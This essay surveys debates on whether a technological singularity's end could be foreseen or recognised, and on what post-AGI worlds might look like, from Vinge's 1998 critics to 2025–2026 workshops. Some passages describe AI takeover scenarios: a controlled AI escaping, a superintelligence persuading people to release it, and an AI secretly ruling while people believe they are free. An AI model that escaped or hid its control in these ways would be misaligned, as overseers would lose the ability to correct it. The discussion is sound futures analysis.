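Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) jumps over the wall. Its characters travel into the future inside bubbles in which time stands still. When they come out fifty million years later, the continents have moved and the rest of humanity is long gone, having vanished in the 23rd century. Each of them has a theory about why. One blames alien invaders, and another thinks people destroyed themselves. A man who left when technology was advancing at its fastest suspects that humanity turned into something greater.

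The travellers can be sure that the acceleration is over on Earth, where there has been no technology but their own for millions of years. But they can't tell extinction from transcendence, because both would leave an empty planet. If everyone died, the singularity ended in the 23rd century, but if people became something greater, it might still be going on elsewhere, or in a form the travellers don't recognise. Vinge suggested in 1998 that people might see a superhuman creation as just another force of nature rather than as an intelligence.

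The novel doesn't quite prove his case, though. The travellers are ignorant mainly because they weren't there. A camera left running in the 23rd century might have shown them whether people had died in a war, but not what the survivors of a transcendence were thinking.

### The replies of 1998

In 1998, Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from scientists, philosophers, novelists and others. Most of these critics accepted that machines could match human minds, which Vinge was used to hearing people doubt. They objected to his claim that what came afterwards was unknowable.

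Bostrom pointed out that this is a very strong claim. It means that people have no way of knowing what the world will be like after the singularity. If they believed it, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell whether a given action would improve the result or ruin it. Bostrom thought the claim created a "mental block", and he offered some predictions to get past it. A superintelligence would spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, economics would explain some of their behavior. And under his track hypothesis, people who knew a superintelligence's values would know where the world was heading. He admitted that this might not tell them much. Someone who knew that it aimed to maximize pleasure might still not know what physical structure would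 produce the most pleasure, or what such pleasure would feel like.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the usual argument for absolute unpredictability, which is that you can't predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, unless you play chess as well as it does. But a beginner could still have predicted with great confidence that Deep Blue would win. The end of a singularity is more like the result of a game than a single move, so it is easier to predict than Vinge's argument suggests. However, the beginner can predict the result only because everyone knows that Deep Blue was built to win. If nobody knew what a superhuman mind was trying to do, nobody could predict where it would end up from its intelligence alone.

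Vinge had compared people's understanding of posthumans to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson replied that goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas people can, and have language to describe almost anything, including minds very different from their own. Groups also manage things that no member fully understands. He wrote that our view of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a wall.

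Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, argued that people can in principle follow any computation, given enough time and memory, so nothing a greater mind did would be beyond them forever. But even a clear explanation may come too late to be useful. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second would need more than six years to follow one second of its search.

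In the email discussion that followed, the programmer Hal Finney considered the comparison from the insect's side. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it flies away from large animals, including people, some of whom carry nets. In that sense it predicts the part of human behaviour that matters most to it. Finney thought people might manage something similar with posthumans. But insects do worse when people change the world around them. Moths can find their way by moonlight but circle electric lamps, which their evolution didn't prepare them for. Vinge worried more about posthumans changing the world in ways people weren't prepared for than about direct threats from them.

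Sandberg complained that discussions tended to stop once someone declared that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. He also thought it made people feel helpless, as though the singularity were destiny. Hanson agreed and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used the word "unknowable" to shut down analysis. But a claim can have these effects and still be true. Sandberg's objection, like Bostrom's point about having no reason to act, is a reason to want better arguments for unknowability, but it doesn't prove that the claim is false.

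Nielsen did more to show that the claim of total unpredictability is false. A prediction needn't be certain to be useful. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but he was clearly more likely to win. The future would be wholly unpredictable only if we had no reason to think any outcome more likely than any other. Physics already gives us such reasons. Sending a signal faster than light would make it possible to send messages into the past, and there is no evidence that anyone can do either.

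People can also discover a technology's limits long before they can build it. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only basic facts that they had known since the 1920s, so they could have found the limit half a century earlier. Nielsen's example from computing is the problem of working out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of the circuit. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer program can solve this efficiently in general, and a superintelligence would face the same limit. Nielsen thought that the limit also held for quantum computers, but nobody has proved that.

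Such limits rule out some futures but leave a vast number possible. Nielsen wasn't sure that people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, since they already struggle to forecast those in their own society. Most of the proposed endings of a singularity are about these institutions.

### What is left of Vinge's claim

Vinge retreated to the weaker claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He still felt that the strong version was right, but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. He had also come to take Hanson's picture more seriously. The conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, while vast unconscious machinery supplied it with extraordinarily good hunches. People could ask such a being whether the singularity was over, and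 it might give the right answer but be unable to explain it, as chess masters sometimes can't explain why a move looks right.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted the milder wording and said the real disagreement was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree a billion years of further progress might produce a world that is very hard to imagine now. Vinge expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson doubted it, partly because computers had become enormously faster over the previous century without economic growth speeding up much.

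So the two agreed that foresight runs out after enough change, but disagreed about how soon that much change would come. This suggests a version of Vinge's claim that survives the criticism. Suppose forecasters can say something useful about the next two doublings of the economy and very little beyond that. If the economy doubles every 15 years, they can see 30 years ahead. If it doubles every month, they can see only two months ahead, though they are no worse at forecasting. They could see further ahead again if growth slowed, so a singularity defined as a prediction horizon could end. Nobody could name the date in advance, because it would be too far ahead to forecast.

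The world after a singularity isn't completely unknowable. Even saying that it will be unrecognisable is a prediction, and Vinge himself kept making predictions. He thought that if the transition was gradual, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

Some endings are also much safer to name in advance than others, but unfortunately the safest are the ones people care about least. An astronomer could measure whether a civilisation's waste heat had stopped rising without understanding its thoughts, so an ending defined by energy or matter should still make sense however strange the minds become. An ending defined by human control makes sense only while there are humans and something recognisable as control, and the idea of control could be hard to apply to minds that merge and split.

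### Horizons that move

Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, wanted to replace "singularity" with "Concept Horizon". A horizon depends on the observer, so different people reach it at different points. Chislenko thought most people had already reached theirs. Nobody had an adequate model of how technology and society shape each other, and most people had never tried to understand this, so the future looked about equally confusing to them whether it was changing quickly or slowly.

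A horizon also retreats as a traveller approaches it. On the email list, Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity would therefore never arrive, because people who made themselves more intelligent would see further ahead. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would regard the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred the word "singularity", because "horizon" implies that the same traveller keeps going. It would be odd, for example, to describe a child as an embryo that sees further.

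If Chislenko is right, the singularity has no single end date. People who keep up with every change never cross the horizon, so for them nothing ends. People who stop trying to understand new technology cross it and stay there. Only someone who falls behind and then catches up experiences an end. For example, a hunter-gatherer who moves to a modern city might be bewildered for years before finding it ordinary, which would be an end for him but not an event in the city's history.

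Chislenko noticed that people also change how they measure progress. They first watched the population explosion, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then the memory and speed of computers. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to the growth of that one thing. He thought this was natural, since people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. Someone who had followed von Foerster in 1960 and watched only population would have declared the acceleration over just as computers were taking off.

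Vinge accepted this but thought computing was a special case, because powerful computers could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence, whereas a larger population or more energy would not by itself. That seems right about when a singularity starts, but it doesn't show that computing will still be the right thing to track at the end.

### Watching from outside and living inside

Observers might disagree even if they watched the same thing at the same time. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then at the Australian National University, imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a virtual world run on computers that keep getting faster. He asked what an intelligence explosion would look like to the programs and to the people outside.

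If the computers speed up the whole virtual world evenly, its inhabitants won't notice unless they can see out, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together. If they can see out, the real world will appear to slow down. At a thousand times human speed, one day outside would seem to last almost three years. The computers' owners might instead use the extra computing power to add inhabitants. The society might then make more discoveries each year, but no individual would become cleverer.

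The programs soon move too fast for people outside to follow. For a while people can record events and study them in slow motion, but they fall further behind. Suppose the society runs at a thousand times human speed and its singularity lasts a month by our clocks. Its inhabitants would live through about 82 years in that month, and people watching the recording at a speed they could follow would need just as long to reach the end.

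Later even recording fails, and people can measure only something coarse, such as heat. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise, and an advanced society would have good reasons to compress its information. Outsiders might see such a society as an interesting physical process rather than a society. He asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one.

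People outside could still notice a physical end. If the programs convert a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, the process stops when the computers are as good as physics allows. If they convert more and more matter, it stops when there is no more within reach, though by then the people outside would probably have been forced to flee or been converted themselves. But steady heat and noise would look the same whether the society had reached a contented maturity, gone to war, or crashed and left its machines running in a loop. Similarly, the travellers in Vinge's novel cannot tell from the silence what happened.

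Hutter calls these scenarios caricatures. A real society would contain both fast and slow minds, and its members would have more evidence because they could compare their experiences. If the programs became cleverer and not just faster, they could tell, because problems they had failed to solve for centuries would become easy. People outside might also keep up better than Hutter expects if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already near it, since they could play the recordings slowly and understand them. He doubts that humans are that near the limit but says he can't rule it out.

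### What a finite stretch of data can show

Vinge suggested a useful symptom to watch for, but it would mark the beginning of a singularity, not its end. In 1998 he thought the most likely obstacle to a singularity was that software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware, so that computers a thousand times more powerful would bring only a modest gain. He would bet on that outcome if programmers kept engineering every detail. If they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology, he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that within ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems as though they were animals. Engineers did turn to such methods, and now train neural networks on examples instead of writing out every rule. They often can't say exactly how the resulting networks work.

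For an ending, the obvious thing to do is to measure capability and see whether it is still speeding up. Ord shows that this can't settle the matter. Suppose f(A) is the speed at which a system improves when its capability is A. The time it needs to go from its present capability, A₀, to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), with A running from A₀ to infinity

If the total time the system will spend across all levels of capability from now on is finite, capability goes to infinity at a definite date. But measurements cover only the levels the system has already reached, and the total depends on all the levels above them.

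For example, suppose two systems double in capability every month. The first goes on doing so forever and never becomes infinite. The second follows exactly the same path until it is ten times as capable as now, after which its speed of improvement rises with the square of its capability. For more than three months, nobody could tell the two apart by measuring them. About six weeks after they part, the second is infinite, at least on paper. (The floor on generation time would prevent this in practice.)

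The same result applies to a slowdown. A system might improve slowly for years while it is in a range of capability where progress is hard, then speed up once it gets past that range, so a long slow stretch doesn't rule out an explosion later. Fast growth can also continue without ever becoming an explosion. In Ord's example, a system's monthly growth rate goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising by 10 percentage points each month. It looks as if the system's capability is heading for infinity, but although it would be about 80 million times its starting level after two years, it would never become infinite.

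Ord still sees some use in measurement. If doubling a system's capability more than doubles its speed of improvement, that is some evidence of an explosion, and a smaller increase in speed is some evidence against one. He also suggests looking at how quickly the generation time is falling and how much further it could fall, and thinks governments might require the leading laboratories to report it. But near the borderline, a tiny difference in the true values determines what happens, and measurements of intelligence are rough.

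A ceiling is just as hard to predict. The table compares a quantity that doubles every month forever with the logistic curve from the earlier example, whose ceiling is a million times its starting value.

| Month | Pure exponential | Logistic curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 3.2% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 115,883 | 11.6% |
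| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 51.2% |

At month 10 the two differ by one part in a thousand, and no test of machine intelligence is anywhere near that precise. If each measurement could be wrong by 10%, the ceiling would become visible only in month 17, three months before the inflexion point. More measurements would help if the errors were random, but not if a flaw in the test made every result too high.

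### When the scale decides the answer

People who agree on the data may still disagree about the trend, because they use different scales. In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Whether an acceleration is over can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a program gains 400 Elo points in one year, 200 in the next and 100 in the year after that. On the Elo scale, the gain halves each year, so the acceleration is clearly over. But the program's odds of beating its original version rise from 1 to 10, then to about 31.6 and then to about 56.2. Those are yearly gains of 9, 21.6 and 24.6, so progress measured by the odds is still speeding up.

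Growth to infinity depends less on the scale used to measure it. If a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that many other ways of measuring it give the same date. The exceptions are pairs of measures in which only one has a maximum. For example, a machine's success rate can't exceed 100%, but as it rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, the average gap between mistakes grows from 10 tasks to 100 to 1,000, with no upper limit.

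Hutter makes the same point with a chess program whose skill, I, rises from 0 towards a perfect score of 1. If someone measures skill as 1/(1 − I) instead, it goes to infinity as the program's play becomes perfect, even though the chess is the same. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible, because a program that scores 0.999 is hardly different from one that scores 1.

The research group METR estimates how long a task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. Many people use this "time horizon" to follow AI progress. Ord thinks it could in principle go to infinity, which would mean only that the system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test. The system might still be poor at learning new things or coming up with original ideas. Newspapers could report the same result as AI reaching infinity or as AI passing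 a test.

### The laboratories' reports of 2026

The AI companies' own reports show how hard it is to recognise an acceleration from the inside. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the laboratory credited more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement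 a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic measured who leads the work, whereas DeepMind's index measures what the work produces. Suppose AI took over 26% of a research project and did its share instantly, while the rest took as long as before. The project would take 74% of the time, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast. That is the largest gain possible from speed alone. If AI did its share no faster than people had, research would not speed up, and the index would be expected to stay steady.

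DeepMind's two statements could also both be true. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that computers had been making engineers more productive for decades without speeding up the improvement of computer chips, because the chips kept getting harder to design. AI might likewise be contributing a lot to DeepMind's research, but only just enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. Checking this would require knowing how fast the index would have risen without AI, and nobody ran that experiment.

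Anthropic's figure has another drawback as a guide to the end. It rose at least 26-fold in six months, but it can't rise even fourfold from here, because a share can't exceed 100%. On a graph it would climb steeply and then level off as it neared full automation, which is when research is fastest in the phases that Ord describes. A reader could therefore mistake the fastest period for the end of the acceleration.

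If people with access to a laboratory's internal data can't agree on whether AI is speeding up its research, outsiders will find it hard to agree on when the acceleration has stopped. Hindsight would help them, as it helps economists. The American recession that began in December 2007 ended in June 2009, but the committee that dates recessions didn't announce this until September 2010, because it wanted to be sure. A delay of 15 months does little harm when the economy grows by a few per cent a year. But if growth had settled at one doubling a month, the economy would grow more than 30,000-fold during a delay that long.

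## What the world afterwards might be like

The philosopher David Chalmers thought humans would have four options in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. In isolation, people and machines have little to do with each other, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. In inferiority, they share a world but the machines are far more capable. In integration, people become superintelligent too, by enhancing their brains or uploading their minds.

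Chalmers preferred integration. He thought isolation would keep people from seeing progress elsewhere. He thought inferiority might not be workable, because the machines would think so much faster than humans, and he expected it to make human lives less significant even if the machines cared about human happiness above everything else.

Someone who knew which option had come about would still know little about daily life. People in a position of inferiority could live like pampered pensioners or like zoo animals. Physics and economics determine some of the details, such as how much energy is available and what happens to wages when employers can copy their workers. But whether the machines treat people as pensioners or as zoo animals depends on the values of the machines or of whoever controls them.

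Machines' intelligence might limit which values they are likely to have. David Hume thought that reason could serve any goal, in which case we couldn't predict from the machines' intelligence how they would treat people. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would be moral, so an intelligence explosion might also make the machines kinder. Chalmers leans towards Hume. He adds that humans probably wouldn't survive in the long run if the machines valued scientific progress and were merely indifferent to people.

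### Tests for a posthuman world

Bostrom called a condition posthuman if it met at least one of the criteria in this table, which include some numerical thresholds for how different the world would have to be.

| Test | Could people pass it without a singularity? |
|---|---|
| More than a trillion people | In principle, but it would take about 570 years at the recent growth rate of 0.85%, and that rate is falling |
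| Life expectancy above 500 years | Yes, if medicine cut the risk of death to one in 500 a year at every age |
| A large part of the population is more than two standard deviations above today's cleverest person | Hardly, since these people would be superhuman minds in Vinge's sense |
| Most people control nearly everything they see, hear and feel, most of the time | Yes, with good enough virtual reality |
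| Psychological suffering is rare | Yes, with better drugs or gene editing |
| Any other change as profound as these | It depends on the change |

The life expectancy test is easier to pass than it looks. Bostrom points out that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average, and the test requires only half that. Passing the test of suffering might not require clever machines either. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of hopeful futures, describes the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to re-engineer the biology that produces pain and depression.

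The intelligence test is much harder. If ability follows a bell curve, the most intelligent of 8.3 billion people should be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average. A large part of the population would have to be two standard deviations above that person, which corresponds to an IQ of about 225, if IQ is meaningful at that level. These people would presumably do research, and might start an intelligence explosion if one hadn't already happened.

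Because meeting one test is enough to count as posthuman, the world could become posthuman slowly, through medicine alone. Bostrom thought technology was unlikely to stop for good before then. That would require every country and underground laboratory to give up research for tens of thousands of years, and any surveillance or mind control strong enough to ensure this might itself change human life enough to count as posthuman.

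Bostrom conceded that his tests are vague and arbitrary. A bigger problem for anyone wondering what the future would be like is that the tests measure only how different it would be, so a future with a trillion slaves and one with a trillion happy people would both pass.

### The solved world

If machines become better than people at everything, the most comfortable outcome for people is that machines do everything for them. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. Human labour then becomes obsolete, and human nature becomes "entirely malleable". He calls this a solved world and asks what people would do all day.

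Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with earlier, "shallow" utopias, in which scarcity and sickness remain but the government shares out goods fairly and everyone gets good health care. Bostrom makes a similar distinction about work, using "shallow redundancy" for the case where machines take all the jobs. People have coped without jobs before, and he thinks they could again if schools and customs prepared them for lives of art, sport, friendship and conversation.

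Deep redundancy would extend to free time, because much of what people do in it is also a means to something else. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) gives two examples from the book. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their muscles while they slept, and nobody would need to study if a machine could edit the knowledge into their brains. People could still jog or learn Greek, but only because they enjoyed it.

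Physics allows enough wealth for this. The Sun's output, divided equally among 8.3 billion people, would give each of them over 2,000 times as much power as the whole world now uses. But if the population consisted of software and doubled every month, in less than four years each member's share would fall to what an average person uses today. So ending scarcity depends on a decision about reproduction as well as on technology.

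Some goods would stay scarce however rich everyone became. Suppose a thousand families want the hundred houses on a beautiful bay. If all their incomes rise a thousandfold, the price can rise a thousandfold too, and the same hundred families get the houses. *Mapping Positive Visions* makes this point about all positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than others. Status is an example, since only ten people could be in the top ten at chess even if a machine made everyone a better player. *New Book Summary*, a newsletter's account of Bostrom's book, notes that he accepts the point about status.

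Fairness would also remain a problem. Paying everyone in the world $10,000 a year would cost $83 trillion, over two-thirds of the world's current annual output. If output rose tenfold, it would cost about 7% of output, but someone would still have to agree to pay. Wealth also wouldn't settle a dispute between two religions over one holy site. According to the survey, a lottery is the standard answer, but nobody has worked out how to run or enforce one in such cases.

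Nobody could get other people's free choices on demand. A man who wants his daughter to forgive him couldn't have a machine do it for her, and an imitation daughter who always forgave him wouldn't be what he wanted. This is partly good news, because it gives people something to do that machines can't do better. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, one source of purpose Bostrom considers is a friend who asks for something only you can give.

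Bostrom also suggests that machines could give people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. But Hammerton points out that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and people in a solved world would have nothing to add. Bostrom replies that it might be enough to love and appreciate what is good, and that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any missing meaning. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never says how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning, which people would need to know before deciding whether to live in such a world.

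Calum Chace, who writes about AI, doubts that the world can be solved, because every problem people have solved so far has revealed several new ones. He expects a world that is very good and gets a little better every day. He may be right about the problems, but machines would presumably be better at solving the new ones too, so people would still be redundant. Arena Magazine calls it a "fantasy" that humans would rule a solved universe while keeping their Stone Age bodies and desires. This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who expects human nature to become malleable, but it raises a problem for him. If people can edit their desires, someone who finds life pointless can remove the feeling instead of finding a point. The hard question would then be which desires to have, and no machine could answer it without starting from some values.

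All of this depends on Bostrom's assumption that people have already made AI safe and governed it well. He assumes this to explore the questions that would remain. His account of a solved world therefore describes what success would be like, but gives no reason to expect it.

### A society of copied minds

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world with similar technology and a very different standard of living. He supposes that engineers learn to scan human brains and emulate them on computers before anyone builds another kind of machine as capable. He calls the emulations ems. Ems are human minds in computers, so this is a form of integration, but most people alive at the time would take no part in it.

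Ems are poor because they are easy to copy. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run an em and a good em lawyer earns $100. Anyone can make a profit of $99 an hour by running another copy of the lawyer, so the copies multiply until the wage is close to $1. Human lawyers have to compete at that wage too. Thomas Malthus made the same argument about the poor in 1798, and Bostrom explains that his prediction failed because economies grew faster than populations. No economy could outgrow a population that can copy itself in minutes or hours. Bostrom therefore agrees that uploads could quickly end up in Malthus's trap "unless reproduction were limited".

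In Hanson's account, most ems are copies of a few hundred of the most productive people, so an em would have many colleagues who share its name and remember the same childhood. Some copies would exist for only a few hours, to do one task, and then end or retire to a slower, cheaper computer. Ems would work most of the time, but subsistence needn't be squalid for them, because they would never be hungry or ill and a virtual palace costs little more to run than a virtual hut.

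A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human. A message sent 15 kilometres and back at the speed of light takes a ten-thousandth of a second, which an em would experience as a tenth of a second, about the longest delay that is comfortable in conversation. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities, partly to keep these delays short. Biological humans would live elsewhere, retired on their investments. If the economy doubled every month and investments kept pace, savings of $10,000 would grow to about $41 million in a year. People with no savings would have no way to earn any, and would depend on charity.

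Hanson thinks the age of em might last only a year or two in ordinary human time before something else replaced it. For ems running at a thousand times human speed, that would be one or two thousand years, long enough for their own empires and religions to rise and fall.

The low wages follow from economics if anyone may copy a mind and sell its labour. A worldwide limit on copying would keep wages up, but any city that ignored the limit could undercut the others. Hanson's assumption that emulations come first looks much weaker than it did in 2016. Neural networks trained on data can already do work that used to need experts, but nobody has emulated a human brain. If this continues, AI systems without human desires will already be common when ems arrive. Wages could still fall to the cost of computing, since AI systems are as easy to copy as ems, but the workers wouldn't be people with human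 memories and friendships.

### Living apart

Isolation, which sounds like the least ambitious of Chalmers's options, might require machines to give up very little. If they left people the Sun and took all the other stars in the galaxy, they would give up one star in 200 billion, and people would still have vastly more energy than they now use. *Mapping Positive Visions* calls such a settlement a cosmic bargain.

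A related proposal in the survey, stratified utopia, divides the universe between people with different kinds of values. People who care about families, parties and sacred places mostly want things near the Earth, so distant galaxies could go to people who want the greatest possible amount of happiness, wherever it is. Each group might get 99% of what it wants.

People could rely on a bargain only if the machines had some reason to keep it. They might refuse to release an AI until it promised to leave them the Sun, but they would have to know whether the promise was sincere. The survey points out that anyone who could read the machine's mind well enough to check could probably have built an AI that shared human values, and would not need to bargain. Leaving people the Sun would also be difficult at first, because it would supply practically all the machines' energy until they reached other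 stars.

People might also want to live apart from each other. Under what the survey calls liberal pluralism, different groups pursue their own ideas of a good life, and anyone may leave a group that mistreats them. But someone would have to enforce the right to leave, even against a superintelligence, and nobody could leave the enforcer's territory. It is also unclear what leaving would mean for a mind that runs on someone else's computer, or for a traveller whose destination will have changed completely by the time she arrives.

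### Tegmark's twelve futures

The physicist Max Tegmark described a wider range of possibilities in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found. The last column of the table lists what each state's survival would depend on.

| Scenario | Who rules | Are humans free? | Could it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Nobody, but there are property rights | Yes, if they own enough | While stronger minds respect human property |
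| Egalitarian utopia | Nobody owns property, and everyone has an income | Yes | Until uploads multiply or someone builds a superintelligence |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI, openly | Only within strict rules | While the AI's values stay the same |
| Protector god | An AI, in secret | They feel free | While the AI's values stay the same |
| Gatekeeper | People, except on one matter | Yes, but they can't build a second superintelligence | Probably, since the AI exists to prevent change |
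| Enslaved god | Whoever controls the AI | It depends on the controllers | Until the AI escapes or the controllers fall out |
| Zookeeper | An AI | No | While the AI wants a zoo |
| Conquerors | AI | They are dead | Yes, without people |
| Descendants | AI | Yes, until they die out | Yes, without people |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | No | While it catches everyone who breaks the ban on AI |
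| Reversion | People without modern technology | Within their traditions | Until someone reinvents the technology |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | They are dead | Yes |

Most of these fit Chalmers's options. Humans are extinct in three, and clearly inferior under the dictator, the protector and the zookeeper. The libertarian and egalitarian utopias are partly integrated, because they include cyborgs and uploads as well as ordinary people. But Chalmers's options don't include the enslaved god, a machine that is more intelligent than its owners and still obeys them. He thought a superintelligence able to talk to people would almost certainly persuade someone to release it, so he may not have expected this arrangement to last.

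Freedom and safety don't always go together. The protector god keeps people happy and lets them believe that they control their own lives, and many doubt that it exists. But they have no control over anything that matters to its goals, because they can't stop, reverse or redirect its decisions, and they could never discover this by asking whether they felt free. Under the gatekeeper, people govern themselves in everything except technological progress, which the AI stops for good at a level it has chosen. That limit could matter more than everything people still control.

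Tegmark's list shows how many arrangements are possible, but he describes each as covering the whole world. Human societies have rarely been so uniform. A libertarian city, a human zoo and a surveillance state could exist on the same planet, at least for a time, and their relations with one another might matter more than life inside any of them. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have recently begun to study, under the name of post-AGI equilibria, whether the gentler ones could survive alongside the others.

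### Whether decent values can compete

An equilibrium here means a state of the world that nobody has both the power and the motive to upset. In July 2025, a workshop discussed whether any such state would be good for people. *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025) is a longer version of one of the main talks. Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks biological humans will clearly be unable to compete as workers once technology is advanced enough. People who hope that customers will always want human priests and poets are assuming that the customers will be humans who still have money.

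But people could lose to AI systems as workers without losing altogether, if the AI systems earned money and fought wars on their behalf. Carlsmith compares this to parents hiring a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. Carlsmith finds this vision of the future strange, but assumes for the sake of argument that it works and asks whether good values could still lose.

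Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about cases where an agreement would help both sides, because better technology should make agreements easier to reach and enforce. In an arms race, for example, both countries would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else. An agreement would also help two civilisations that would otherwise waste the universe's resources in a race to settle it.

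The other danger is an opponent that values the race itself. Under the "strategy-stealing" argument, which Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, good values have no built-in disadvantage, because a kind person can compete exactly as a ruthless one would and then use what they win to do good. Carlsmith's counterexample is a civilisation of "locusts" that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A civilisation that wanted to live in the galaxy couldn't copy this strategy without destroying what it was competing for, and it couldn't negotiate with the locusts because they have no wish to stop.

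Such a small advantage could be enough. If a careful civilisation set out a million years before the locusts and they travelled 1% faster, they would overtake it 101 million years into its journey. By then it would have covered less than 1% of the distance to the farthest galaxies that anyone could ever reach. But it might be safe if its ships already travelled at 99.999% of the speed of light, because the locusts could then be at most 0.001% faster and would need about 100 billion years to catch up. Carlsmith mentions people who are confident that a settled galaxy would also be easy to defend, but he is less sure.

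Good values may be a handicap in other ways. Decent people may refuse to lie or cause suffering, and they may have fragile biological humans to protect. They may also spend resources on making sure their descendants share their values, while a rival doesn't care what its descendants want. So each of Chalmers's options has a drawback under competition. Inferior humans take resources to look after, isolated ones have a border that somebody has to defend, and integrated ones would be under pressure to give up whatever made them slower than machines.

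The obvious remedy is to ban creating locusts, and perhaps to limit reproduction, weapons and the settlement of space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need many such restrictions, but they frighten him, because a power strong enough to enforce them could also become a tyranny or stop all growth and learning. He compares such a power to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him.

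It isn't certain that locusts would exist or win. Carlsmith remarks that competitiveness has no single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land. A world of locusts might also be less bleak than it sounds. They would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and if any intelligent mind that reflects on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about such a world as they now feel about nature, which has good and bad sides and involves a great deal of killing.

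Other speakers at the workshop disagreed about how competition between states affects their citizens. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), Morgan MacInnes of the University of Toronto argued that competition sometimes forces governments to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell, of the research group GovAI, replied that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which citizens keep their welfare. Both could be right, in which case the number of competing states, currently far more than two, would matter a great deal.

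The workshop's organiser concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive, and that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, which announced a third meeting for May 2026, still left open whether any equilibrium preserves human values that don't help anyone compete.

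### A place to choose from

MacAskill thinks people should stop trying to describe the final state. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) points out that the perfect societies imagined by earlier writers, from Plato on, tend to look horrible to later generations, and that the ones we imagine would probably look just as bad to our descendants. He proposes aiming for a viatopia, a temporary stage from which society would be likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knew what that future was. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still be sure that an education will help. The long reflection that MacAskill and Ord used to promote is one possible viatopia.

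MacAskill bases his account of what a viatopia would contain on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who listed things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Societies might need similar goods whatever future they prefer. MacAskill suggests wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to trade and to avoid wars, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, help better arguments win over time, and need to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it.

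On the Effective Altruism Forum copy of MacAskill's essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, one reader asked how this advice differs from solving the most urgent problems one at a time, since most of these goods would also help with that. The essay contains an example that shows a real difference. About 60 million people die every year, and someone who was solving urgent problems might rush to build an AI that could cure their diseases. Someone who was aiming for a viatopia might accept a delay to make sure that people could still correct their mistakes afterwards. If the delay turned out to be unnecessary, many people would have died who could have been saved.

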